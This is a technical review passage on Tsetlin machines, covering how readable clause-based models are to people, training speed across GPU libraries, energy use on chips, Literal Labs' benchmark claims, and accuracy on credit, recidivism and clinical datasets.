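### Simulating a model, understanding its parts and understanding its training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of transparency in a model. Simulatability means a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means people understand the training, for instance because they can prove it reaches a unique solution.

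Tsetlin machines do best on decomposability, since a clause such as "stable income and no past default" makes sense on its own. The reader must know what the features mean, so the fraud model with unnamed features would not be decomposable. Tsetlin machines are only partly algorithmically transparent. Each training step is simple, but the convergence theorems cover only small formulas, and two runs can produce different clauses.

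Simulatability depends on size. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be huge while any one decision follows a short path through it. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions per decision. But if a machine decides by a vote between equal numbers of positive and negative clauses, all with the same weight, a reader has to check at least half of them to be certain of the answer. With 20,000 clauses, that is at least 10,000 checks per decision.

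Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Experiments can test how large a rule system can get before people lose track of it.

### Tables, lists and sets of rules

An early experiment by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared several ways of presenting a credit-scoring model to inexperienced users. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the result: people preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats.

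A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each, like the eight-row table for the loan model. A full table doubles in length with each added true/false feature, so 20 features would need over a million rows.

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared two kinds of rule model that diagnosed diseases from medical records. One was a decision list, or rule list, of 11 rules, and the other was a decision set of 12 unordered rules with about three conditions each. Each of 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford saw one model, answered ten true/false questions and described two diseases in words.

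| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True/false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions of a disease | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students who read the rule list often forgot that a rule applies only when no earlier rule does. Clauses in a Tsetlin machine have no order, so people reading them can't make this mistake.

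Another advantage of the decision set over Tsetlin machines was that a single rule usually determined the diagnosis, because Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the method to penalise overlap between rules. A Tsetlin machine needs overlap because its answer comes from many clauses firing together. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes the resulting problem in other models that add up rules. When rules about the same features fire with opposite effects, readers can't take any one of them as the model's conclusion. The paper examines fitted models rather than readers, so how much this confuses people is unknown.

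The true/false questions had the form "given these symptoms, can you be absolutely sure that the patient has this disease?", so readers had to judge whether the symptoms were a sufficient reason for the diagnosis. In a decision set with little overlap, this mostly means looking for one rule whose conditions are all met, whereas in a vote the reader has to consider every combination of votes the other clauses could cast. Someone who sees the clause "D" in the loan model might well wrongly say that a past default guarantees a refusal, when an applicant with a default and low debt gets the loan.

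Even short lists can mislead in this way. *No silver bullet* gives a list of five rules in which the rule that decides a case uses five features. The first two features are enough to guarantee the answer, because the other rules give the same answer for every other combination of the remaining three. A reader who copied out the rule as the reason would include three unnecessary conditions.

### What slows readers down

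Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make rule sets hardest for people to use. They wrote rules by hand about the food and medicine preferences of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one input would change whether a recommendation was right.

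Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added roughly ten seconds to the time people took to answer, or about one second per line. Each additional concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy or grumpy", added about six seconds. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was written out in full every time. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect.

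None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so participants took longer on harder tasks.

At one second per extra line, reading 20,000 clauses would take five and a half hours for one decision. The actual time would probably be longer, since people tire, and Lage's participants could skip lines that did not apply. New concepts also make the more elaborate machines harder to read. In stacked Tsetlin machines and the GraphTM, a literal can stand for another clause or a message, which the reader has to look up, as Lage's participants had to look up the named concepts.

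### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

Banks and hospitals want their staff to notice when a model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do, in four experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

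People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

More worryingly, people in the first experiment who saw the model's weights were less likely to correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. These mistakes were predictions that were far too high for unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. When they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People also corrected more mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

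The participants were laypeople, and a doctor might spot a strange case more easily. But the most complicated model had only eight weights. If those can distract people from an apartment with too many bathrooms, several hundred firing clauses could easily make people miss a strange case.

### Experiments from 2026

Recent work has not settled whether rules are easier to use than weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the decisions of a small neural network that classified mushrooms or wines. Participants saw a decision tree two or three levels deep, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. The explanations agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so applying them perfectly would score 90%, while guessing would score 50%.

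For mushrooms, people with the tree in front of them scored 78.7%, against 65.6% for people with the weights. When the tree was out of sight, their score fell to 63.9%, so they had not really learned the rules. People who had seen the weights did about as well with or without them. For wines, people who had seen the weights did better from memory than people who had seen the tree, at 72.3% against 63.9%. They were also better at finding one change that would reverse the network's decision, which is what a refused borrower would want to know, at 43.6% against 26.8%. All these scores probably overstate how well the general public would do, because another 300 people failed the screening questions and did not take part.

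A Tsetlin machine combines rules with a vote, so this experiment doesn't directly show how it would do. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) has the closest thing to a readable vote, in a study that rewrote equations predicting loan defaults and fraud in several simpler forms. One of them, a tally, predicts default "when at least 6 of the 7 conditions hold". This is a vote among seven clauses with one literal each. A scorecard does the same with points, which work like clause weights.

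All 36 respondents saw these forms, as well as the equation itself and a sentence listing which features should be high or low. With every form, respondents correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction 92–100% of the time. AI researchers mostly preferred the tally or scorecard (72% of choices), while people in finance and risk mostly preferred the sentence (57%). Developers may therefore be poor judges of what their users find readable.

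But the simple votes were much less accurate. On the loan data, the seven-feature equation scored 0.885 on a measure of how well it picked out defaulters, where random guessing would score 0.101. The scorecard scored 0.329 and the tally 0.300. Lumadjeng and colleagues had split every number at its median without looking for better thresholds. A Tsetlin machine with several thresholds per number and longer clauses should lose less accuracy, but it would also be harder to read than seven conditions.

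The study most relevant to larger machines is *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026). Its system predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer, using 207 rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each. Every rule that matches the patient adds its weight to the score for one answer, much as weighted clauses do. For four patient profiles, 29 participants rated the matching rules and two summaries of them on a scale from 1 to 5.

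| | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Chart of the main factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of the main factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of other participants, so technical training does not seem to make raw rules much more attractive. But people can rate an explanation highly and still misunderstand it, and Umbrico and colleagues did not test what participants understood.

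They tested how well different rankings of the features matched the model's behaviour by replacing a patient's top-ranked features with values from other patients and measuring how far the model's support for its answer fell. The average fall was 0.26 for the ranking behind the summaries that people preferred to the rules. It was 0.30 for a simple count of how often each feature occurs in the matching rules, which is very close to Blakely and Granmo's local score for clauses. SHAP, a post-hoc method that doesn't use the rules, did best at 0.38, although its top ten features changed considerably depending on which patients it used for comparison.

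### The study that is missing

Apart from Umbrico's system, the models in these experiments had at most a dozen rules, or a similarly small number of weights or tree branches. Some Tsetlin machines are that small, such as the two-clause bankruptcy model. But even the smallest digit classifier from Abeyrathna and colleagues has 2,500 clauses, about 200 times as many rules as Lakkaraju's students read. Shortening its clauses to an average of 2.1 literals makes each one easier to read and lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points, but doesn't reduce the number of clauses.

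In a direct test, researchers would recruit loan officers and randomly assign each of them to one model of the same loan data: a Tsetlin machine with 10, 50 or 500 clauses, a rule list, a scorecard, or a neural network shown either with SHAP explanations or with its predictions alone. The officers would predict the model's decisions on new applicants, name a change that would reverse a refusal, and look for a fault, such as a group of applicants for whom a past default counts in favour of a loan. The researchers would plant the fault in the training data so that every model could learn it, and check that each one had.

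The main measures should be the share of faults found, the share of correct answers and the time taken. The officers should also state the model's rule in their own words, because people can predict a model's decisions without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants who saw fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions, but only 12 of them could name the feature behind those decisions. If officers given 500 clauses found no more faults than officers who saw only predictions, a machine of that size would not be readable in practice.

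## Training time, memory and energy as machines grow

Even a machine that nobody can read might be useful if training and running it takes little time, memory and energy. A Tsetlin machine evaluates clauses with true/false operations and counts their votes by addition, so it avoids the multiplications that take up most of a neural network's computation. How much this saves depends on how large the machine has to be.

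### What determines the cost

The memory needed for training depends mainly on the number of counters, which is the number of clauses times the number of literals. In the library comparison by Thambawita and colleagues, the IMDb model has 20,000 × 10,000 = 200 million counters, which take up about 200 MB at one byte each. Doubling the vocabulary would double this, even if no clause used the new words.

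Training time also depends on the number of examples. With 25,000 training reviews, a simple program would check a literal against a clause up to 5 trillion times in each pass through the data. A convolutional machine repeats the checks for every patch. On one processor core, a pass through MNIST took 9.3 seconds for a flat machine with 2,000 clauses per class and 354 seconds for a convolutional one.

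A machine takes much less memory once trained, because it needs only one bit per counter to record whether the literal is in the clause. This cuts the IMDb model to 25 MB. Software can save more by storing only the included literals, which make up about 1% of the total in a typical trained machine, according to *TsetlinKWS* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The processor in *Low-Energy Reduced RISC-V Instruction Subset Processor for Tsetlin Machine Inference at the Edge* (2026) stores a 16-bit number for each included literal. A clause that includes 10 of 128 literals then takes 20 bytes, compared with 128 bytes using one-byte flags or 16 bytes using one-bit flags. The list therefore takes less memory than one-bit flags only when clauses include fewer than one literal in 16.

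*Increasing the Inference and Learning Speed of Tsetlin Machines with Clause Indexing* (Gorji, Granmo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that lists, for each literal, the clauses it would make false if it were false. The program therefore doesn't have to evaluate every clause in full. This made classification up to 15 times faster and learning up to three times faster. Learning probably gains less because feedback also changes the counters of excluded literals.

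### Training the clauses in parallel

Clauses affect each other's training only through the vote sum, so most of the work suits a graphics processor (GPU), which has thousands of small cores. But a clause can't get feedback until all the others have voted.

*Massively Parallel and Asynchronous Tsetlin Machine Architecture Supporting Almost Constant-Time Scaling* (Abeyrathna, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) removed the wait by storing a vote sum for every training example. Each clause has its own thread, a separate stream of computation, which processes each example.

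1. It reads the stored vote sum and calculates the clause's chance of feedback.
2. If the clause is selected, it applies Type I or Type II feedback as usual.
3. It compares the clause's new output with the output recorded for this example last time.
4. If the output has changed, it corrects the stored vote sum.

The stored sums are usually out of date, because other clauses have changed since they last processed the example. They become exact only if the clauses stop changing. The method also needs one extra bit for each pair of clause and example, which would take 62.5 MB for the IMDb model.

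Abeyrathna and colleagues report that learning time was almost constant from 20 to 7,000 clauses. On one language dataset, 128 times as many clauses took only 40% longer. The total amount of computation still grew, but their GPU had 5,120 cores and a small machine left most of them idle, so extra clauses added little time until the cores were busy. Beyond that point, time grew roughly in proportion to the number of clauses. Their speed-ups of up to 50 times in classification come from comparing a GPU with a single processor core.

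They found no significant loss of accuracy from the outdated sums. In a test of spotting news articles on an unfamiliar topic, the parallel version scored lower than the standard one, 79.0% against 82.3%, with standard deviations below half a point. Outdated sums are probably not the reason, because a sequential version with clause indexing scored 79.4%.

A later comparison by Thambawita and colleagues is less reassuring. The IMDb accuracy of PyTsetlinMachineCUDA, Granmo's software for this architecture, rose and fell between passes. Outdated vote sums could have caused these swings, though nobody seems to have tested this.

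### Six libraries on ten benchmarks

Thambawita and colleagues published their comparison in November 2026 to introduce their own library, torchtsetlin. They pre-registered the comparison, fixing the plan before collecting results, and they list every departure from that plan. All ten benchmarks come from the older libraries or the papers behind them. Every library received the same true/false data and the published settings, and ran on the same computer, which had a 16-core processor and an RTX 3090 GPU.

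The developers of the winning library chose the rules of the comparison, which could have biased it in their favor. That risk is smaller because Granmo, one of the three authors, also wrote or co-wrote four of the five rival libraries, and because anyone can rerun the comparison with a public script.

The standard algorithm updates the counters after every example, which leaves a GPU mostly idle. Torchtsetlin processes a batch of examples together in four stages.

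1. It evaluates all the clauses on all the examples in the batch.
2. It selects clauses for feedback separately for each example, with the usual probabilities.
3. It counts how many upward and downward pushes each counter is due.
4. It draws the number of pushes that take effect and moves each counter once.

Suppose s is 10, and a literal is true in 12 examples where its clause fires and gets Type I feedback. The standard algorithm would make 12 separate random choices, each with a 0.9 chance of moving the literal's counter up one step. Torchtsetlin makes a single draw from the binomial distribution to get the total number of steps, which is 10.8 on average.

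| Seconds per training pass | Older library, one CPU core | PyTsetlinMachineCUDA | torchtsetlin, batches of 16 or 32 | torchtsetlin, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| MNIST, flat | 9.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 354 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| IMDb | not run | 21.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

With batches of 100, torchtsetlin trained 2.4 to 10.9 times faster than PyTsetlinMachineCUDA, the fastest earlier GPU library, on all but the two smallest benchmarks. Its documentation recommends batches of 16 to 64, and with batches of 16 or 32 it was only 1.3 to 5.2 times faster. On the smallest problems, an ordinary processor is faster than a GPU, because the GPU spends most of its time starting tasks. An older library is the better choice for training without a GPU, since torchtsetlin took 69.6 seconds per pass on flat MNIST with 16 processor threads.

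Large batches can sharply reduce accuracy. On the two-dimensional noisy XOR problem, accuracy fell from 99.6% with batches of 50 to 92.5% with 100, 75.8% with 200 and 60.5% with 500. Every example in a batch uses the vote sums from the start of the batch, so the voting target T can't stop feedback in time, and one counter can receive hundreds of updates at once. A flat MNIST machine also did poorly with batches of 1,024, scoring between 71% and 81%.

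Very large batches don't save time, because they need more passes over the training data. A convolutional machine with 64,000 clauses per class took 14.1 GPU hours to reach its best accuracy with batches of 1,024, and 1.75 GPU hours with batches of 16.

### Whether more clauses help

Training larger machines faster is useful only if they are more accurate than smaller ones. Thambawita and colleagues trained convolutional machines on MNIST with between 1,000 and 64,000 clauses per class. With batches of up to 64, accuracy stayed between 99.02% and 99.29%. They ran each setting once, so differences of this size are mostly noise, and adding clauses brought no clear gain.

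Gains from larger machines also shrink on harder datasets than MNIST, where accuracy has more room to improve. On CIFAR-10, the composite of 22 machines had nearly stopped improving at its largest size. Abeyrathna and colleagues found that errors in predicting bicycle rentals fell as they added clauses, but across their datasets, going beyond 7,000 clauses did not significantly improve accuracy. On IMDb, Hnilov's two fuzzy clauses did slightly better than the 200 MB machine's 20,000 strict ones, although the two machines also used different features.

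Researchers have fitted scaling laws for neural networks, formulas that predict how error falls as parameters, training data and computation increase. Developers use them to help decide whether a larger model is worth its cost. Nobody appears to have published a similar law for how error changes with the number of clauses.

A good study would have to adjust T and s at every size, since a badly chosen T could make a large machine look worse than it is. Tarasyuk and colleagues recommend setting T near the square root of half the number of clauses per class, which gives about 32 for 2,000 clauses. The published MNIST settings for that size use a T of 50 without clause weights and 5,000 with them, so the rule doesn't apply to weighted machines. Zeng and colleagues point out that trying each pair of settings takes a full training run. But at 1.75 GPU hours per run, testing 25 pairs on even the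 largest convolutional machine would take less than two days on one GPU.

### Size and data compared with neural networks

The largest Tsetlin machines have roughly as many counters as some language models have parameters. A flat MNIST machine with 64,000 clauses per class has about a billion counters. The CIFAR-10 composite has 14.08 million clauses. If each clause chose from 1,000 literals, roughly the number a smaller composite needs, it would have about 14 billion counters. Steerling-8B, the language model with readable concepts, has 8 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion.

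Model sizes on the same task are a more informative comparison than counts of counters and parameters, because each counter ends up as a single yes or no on whether to include a literal, and nearly always as a no. In MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices, the target accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85%, and the reference model is a small neural network called ResNet-8. According to MLCommons (2025), the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, its networks are typically under 100 kB. The composite scores 82.8%. If it included 1% of its literals and stored each as a 16-bit number, it would take up about 280 MB, nearly 3,000 times the 100 kB figure.

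The gap in training data is wider. Abeyrathna and colleagues used datasets of 300 to 100,000 examples. The Vision Transformer learned from about 300 million images, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of that text has no labels, and clause learners have only limited ways of using unlabelled data, so faster software alone won't close the gap.

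### Why extra layers have not helped much

Neural networks get much of their power from depth, with each layer building on the patterns that the previous one found. Tarasyuk and colleagues tried the same with their stacked machines, using up to five layers with 100 clauses per class in each. They trained each layer for 100 passes through the training data, then froze it before adding the next. The table gives accuracy on new images, with training accuracy in brackets.

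| Dataset | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.58% (97.72%) | 97.42% (99.16%) | 96.90% (99.93%) |
| Handwritten letters | 85.30% (89.47%) | 88.96% (95.37%) | 87.58% (97.25%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.56% (88.92%) | 86.84% (90.65%) | 86.63% (92.41%) |
| Japanese characters | 82.41% (94.37%) | 84.71% (97.06%) | 83.13% (98.87%) |

Accuracy on new images peaked at two layers on all four datasets, while training accuracy kept rising, which is overfitting. A likely reason is that each new layer learns from the same images as the layers below, whose clauses already fit those images too well. The clause outputs would therefore be more reliable on the training images than on new ones.

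Part of the gain from the second layer may come from having more counters. On MNIST, the two-layer machine has about 3.6 million counters. A single-layer machine with 250 clauses per class has slightly more, and one such machine scored 97.04% in an earlier study. Depth itself may therefore add perhaps 0.4 percentage points, although the two studies used different settings.

Frozen layers also can't adapt to one another, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the layers of a neural network or logic-gate network together. Type I and Type II feedback gives an early layer no information about which patterns a later layer needs. Tarasyuk and colleagues got worse results when they trained all the layers at once, perhaps because the later layers' features kept changing.

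### Energy use on chips

Small battery-powered devices are a more promising use. *Low-Power Audio Keyword Spotting using Tsetlin Machines* (2021) describes the first Tsetlin machine chip, which classified iris flowers. Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built and measured a chip for MNIST in *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator*. Its model has 128 shared clauses and takes 5,632 bytes, and the chip classifies 60,300 images per second.

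Lin and colleagues designed a chip to recognise ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", as well as silence and other words. They estimated from the finished layout that it would use 40.8 microwatts at 1.2 volts, then calculated their headline figure of 16.58 microwatts for 0.7 volts. Neither figure was measured on a manufactured chip.

| Task | Design | Accuracy | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
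| MNIST | Tsetlin machine (Tunheim and colleagues) | 97.42% | 8.6 nJ |
| MNIST | Analog convolutional network | 97.9% | 3.32 nJ |
| MNIST | Spiking neural network | 95.35% | 12.92 nJ |
| Spoken commands | Tsetlin machine (Lin and colleagues) | 87.35% | 191 nJ |
| Spoken commands | Four neural networks | 89.5–94.3% | 48–101 nJ |

A nanojoule (nJ) is a billionth of a joule. The figures for spoken commands cover only the part of the chip that classifies the sound, and Lin and colleagues adjusted them to the same manufacturing process.

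On MNIST, the analog network was more accurate and more efficient than the Tsetlin machine, but it was built on a newer process with smaller transistors. Tunheim and colleagues estimate that a trimmed version of their Tsetlin machine would need 4.3 nJ on that process. Digital chips are also less sensitive to temperature and supply voltage than analog ones. However, the Tsetlin machine's 8.6 nJ excludes the energy for moving data on and off the chip. Including it would raise the figure to about 21 nJ, though a finished product would probably need less.

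The speech design used about two to four times as much energy as the neural networks it was compared with and was less accurate. Its logic used only 3.17 microwatts, but reading the model from memory used another 8.77. The neural networks used at most 2.47 microwatts for memory because their models were smaller. Reading the larger model therefore used up the energy saved by avoiding multiplication. Lin and colleagues claim an advantage on a different measure, energy multiplied by chip area, where their design scores 60.2 and the best neural one 66.5 (lower is better). They also acknowledge that claims of efficiency for Tsetlin machines often rest on comparisons with unoptimised neural networks.

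Harder images are also a problem for Tsetlin machine chips. Tunheim and colleagues outline a version of their chip for CIFAR-10 with four specialist Tsetlin machines of 1,000 clauses each, and estimate 79% accuracy. This looks optimistic, because Granmo's composite of the same four types scored 75.1%. Neural network chips already exceed 90% on CIFAR-10.

Tsetlin automata may also be more efficient without clauses. *TsetlinWiSARD* (2026) uses them to train a network of small lookup tables directly on a programmable chip. Training took at least 93.3% less time and 64.2% less power than on two other accelerators, one for Tsetlin machines and one for convolutional networks.

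### Literal Labs' claims

The startup Literal Labs makes the largest efficiency claims. Its *New Standard in Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that the company's model ran 54 times faster and used 52 times less energy than the best published results on the MLPerf Tiny task of detecting machine faults from sound. The model ran on an ordinary microcontroller, and the speed comparison is with the best result on the same hardware.

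These are not official MLPerf Tiny results. Literal Labs ran the independent benchmark itself, and MLCommons does not list the company among the entrants for version 1.2, which it used, or for version 1.3 in September 2025. The benchmark requires a score of at least 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a model separates faulty machines from normal ones. Literal Labs' *Anomaly detection MLPerf Tiny benchmarks with Tsetlin Machines* reports the speed, energy use and model size (7.29 KiB), but not this score.

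The comparison also favours any new design. MLCommons says that entrants in the benchmark's closed division must all run a model mathematically equivalent to the reference neural network, so that the results compare hardware and software, but Literal Labs replaced the model. A neural network built for speed might also beat the reference by a wide margin, so the 54-fold gain can't be credited to clauses alone. A fair test would enter the Literal Labs model and a fast neural network in the open division, which allows any model, and report the accuracy of both.

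Literal Labs now advertises the two figures as a comparison with "neural networks" in general, with accuracy within 2%, and elsewhere claims speed-ups of up to 1,000 times. Granmo chairs its technical steering committee, and its co-founders Alex Yakovlev and Rishad Shafik are co-authors of the MNIST chip paper. The paper's detailed measurements show a small, efficient chip roughly on a par with good neural-network chips, far short of a fiftyfold advantage.

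## Studies on medical, credit and criminal justice data

Tsetlin machines have their best chance of replacing neural networks on tables like a bank's loan data, though several other readable models also work well on them. The data are already in a table with perhaps a few dozen named columns, and a small model may be accurate enough. A bank that decides a few thousand applications a day would gain little from using less energy per decision.

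### Rudin's argument and the replies

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that complex models are often no more accurate than much simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can use more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The CORELS rule list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, is about as accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result with a linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions. Their model was right about 67% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%.

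Rudin's reason for expecting this to be common is that a dataset usually allows many nearly equally good models. Their collection is called the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event:

R(ε) = all models whose error is at most (lowest error) + ε.

Suppose a lender tests models on 1,000 past applicants, and the best is right 75% of the time. The standard error of that score is about 1.4 points, so the lender can't reliably tell whether the best model is really better than one that scores 74%. Many different models may fall within that margin, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is short enough to read. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* that noisy outcomes increase the number of models that perform about equally well. Loan repayment and reoffending are both very noisy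 outcomes.

This makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it can take a lot of computation. Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If a million people take a screening test, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong results. The argument is much weaker for images and raw text, where single features mean little.

Another objection is that almost equally accurate models disagree about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, found that a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy on the COMPAS data could give 17% of people a different prediction from the best model's. The choice of model therefore decides some people's cases whether the model is readable or opaque, but with a readable model, outsiders can at least see which rules were chosen.

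Rudin's claim has to be checked on each dataset, by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

### The integer-weighted machine

Abeyrathna and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind for Tsetlin machines when they introduced whole-number clause weights. They used five small datasets, trained on 80% of each and tested on the rest, and averaged 50 runs. Two are the bankruptcy and balance-scale datasets described earlier. The others cover breast cancer recurrence in 286 patients, heart disease, and "liver disorders", where the task is to predict from blood tests whether someone drinks at least three half-pints of alcohol a day.

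The table gives F1 scores. The additive model is an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each feature and adds the curves' values. The neural network has one hidden layer of five units.

| Dataset | Integer-weighted machine | Standard machine | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Additive model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
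| Balance scale | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Breast cancer | 0.511 | 0.531 | 0.367 | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Liver disorders | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.710 | 0.671 |
| Heart disease | 0.740 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.770 |

The averages come from the paper's result tables because its summary assigns some of them to the wrong methods. The integer-weighted machine has the highest average, as the paper reports, but it leads the additive model only because of the breast cancer data. On the other four datasets, the additive model averages 0.87 and the integer-weighted machine 0.84.

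The breast cancer result is doubtful. About 70% of the patients had no recurrence, so predicting "no recurrence" for everyone would be about 70% accurate. The integer-weighted machine was 60.4% accurate and the additive model 74.5%. The machine has a higher F1 score because it flags many more patients. It found 77% of the recurrences, against 28% for the additive model, but 60% of its warnings were false, against 29%. A hospital that wanted more warnings could lower the additive model's threshold.

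The liver data hardly separate the methods. The reported scores imply that roughly 58% of the people are in the positive class, so answering "yes" for everyone would give an F1 score of about 0.73, which is as good as the best method in the paper.

Additive models have a natural advantage on the balance scale dataset. A scale tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which an additive model can represent exactly, while clauses can only approximate them with many separate conditions.

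More important for readability, the integer-weighted machine reportedly uses 6.5 times fewer literals than the standard machine and 120 times fewer than one with fractional weights. These counts are for each machine at the size that produced its score in the comparison.

| Dataset | Integer weights | No weights | Fractional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 379 | 3,622 | 3,478 |
| Balance scale | 120 | 790 | 66,310 |
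| Breast cancer | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Liver disorders | 9 | 27 | 29 |
| Heart disease | 226 | 346 | 18,528 |
| Average | 147 | 961 | 17,670 |

One dataset, balance-scale, accounts for three quarters of each of the larger averages. Its figure of 66,310 literals comes from a machine with 8,000 clauses. With 500 clauses, the machine with fractional weights needed only 4,406 literals and scored almost as well, 0.926 instead of 0.931. Using that version would cut the ratio from 120 to 36. The ratio of 120 is not typical. Across the five datasets, integer weights reduced the number of literals by a median factor of 6.6 compared with no weights and 9.2 compared with fractional weights.

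The shortest machines were also unreliable. With two clauses, the integer-weighted machine can reduce the bankruptcy problem to the single rule that a company fails if its competitiveness is negative. The published example of this rule scored 98% on the test data. But over 50 runs, two-clause machines averaged 65.4% accuracy and detected only 18% of the bankruptcies, so most runs must have missed the rule. Accuracy reached 99.6% with 100 clauses and 148 literals. A user could train the small machine repeatedly and keep a good result, but an algorithm that searches systematically for short rules would not depend on a lucky run.

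### Reoffending and card fraud

In the 2021 journal version, Abeyrathna and colleagues added the COMPAS data and a set of card transactions. They compared the machine's scores with those Agarwal and colleagues had published for neural additive models, which use a small neural network to learn each feature's curve. The scores were AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

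On COMPAS, the integer-weighted machine beat logistic regression and a decision tree, and was "competitive" with additive models, boosted trees and a deep network. The ranking means little because Agarwal and colleagues' scores ranged only from about 0.72 for the tree to 0.74 for boosted trees. When every method does about equally well, as Rudin would predict, the shortest model is the obvious choice, and here that is the CORELS list. Readers can also see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can object. In a Tsetlin machine, the same preference could be spread over dozens of weighted clauses, which would make it harder to see.

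On the fraud data, the integer-weighted machine beat all the published scores. But the additive models had already reached an AUC of about 0.98, and a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when fraud is rare. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. A model that caught 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest transactions would raise about 3,290 alarms, of which 443 would be correct. Most of the features also have no names, so a higher score on this dataset does not show that a readable model can replace an opaque one.

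### Clinical studies

The first test of a Tsetlin machine on medical data was to detect allergies in patient records. In *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2018) turned hospital records into 38,876 true/false features and used a machine with 500 clauses.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 69.9 |
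| Logistic regression | 69.6 |
| Tsetlin machine | 69.3 |
| Neural network | 67.2 |
| Support vector machine | 63.7 |
| Decision tree | 57.9 |

The margins of error are about 7 to 8 points for the top three, so they effectively tied. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are both linear models, which suggests that combining words with AND did not help much. On the only medical dataset of the three, the machine did no better than methods that are decades old, although Berge and colleagues call their results across all three "quite conclusive". The medical records are not public, and Berge and colleagues don't report how many there were or who labelled them.

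Their example of learning also shows why medical text is hard. A clause first requires the words "reacts" and "Voltaren", a painkiller. When it wrongly fires on a patient without the allergy, Type II feedback adds the condition that the word "not" is absent. That works for a short phrase, but the features cover a whole document. A long patient record will almost always contain "not", so the clause would hardly ever fire.

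Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2023) returned to allergy detection five years later in *Combining unsupervised, supervised and rule-based learning*. *Machine learning-driven clinical decision support system for concept-based searching* describes a field trial of a record-searching system in a Norwegian hospital, motivated by the danger of undisclosed allergies during surgery. The trial is the closest this line of research has come to everyday care. However, it tested a search tool rather than a diagnosis, and it would count as a trial of a Tsetlin machine only if clauses did the classification.

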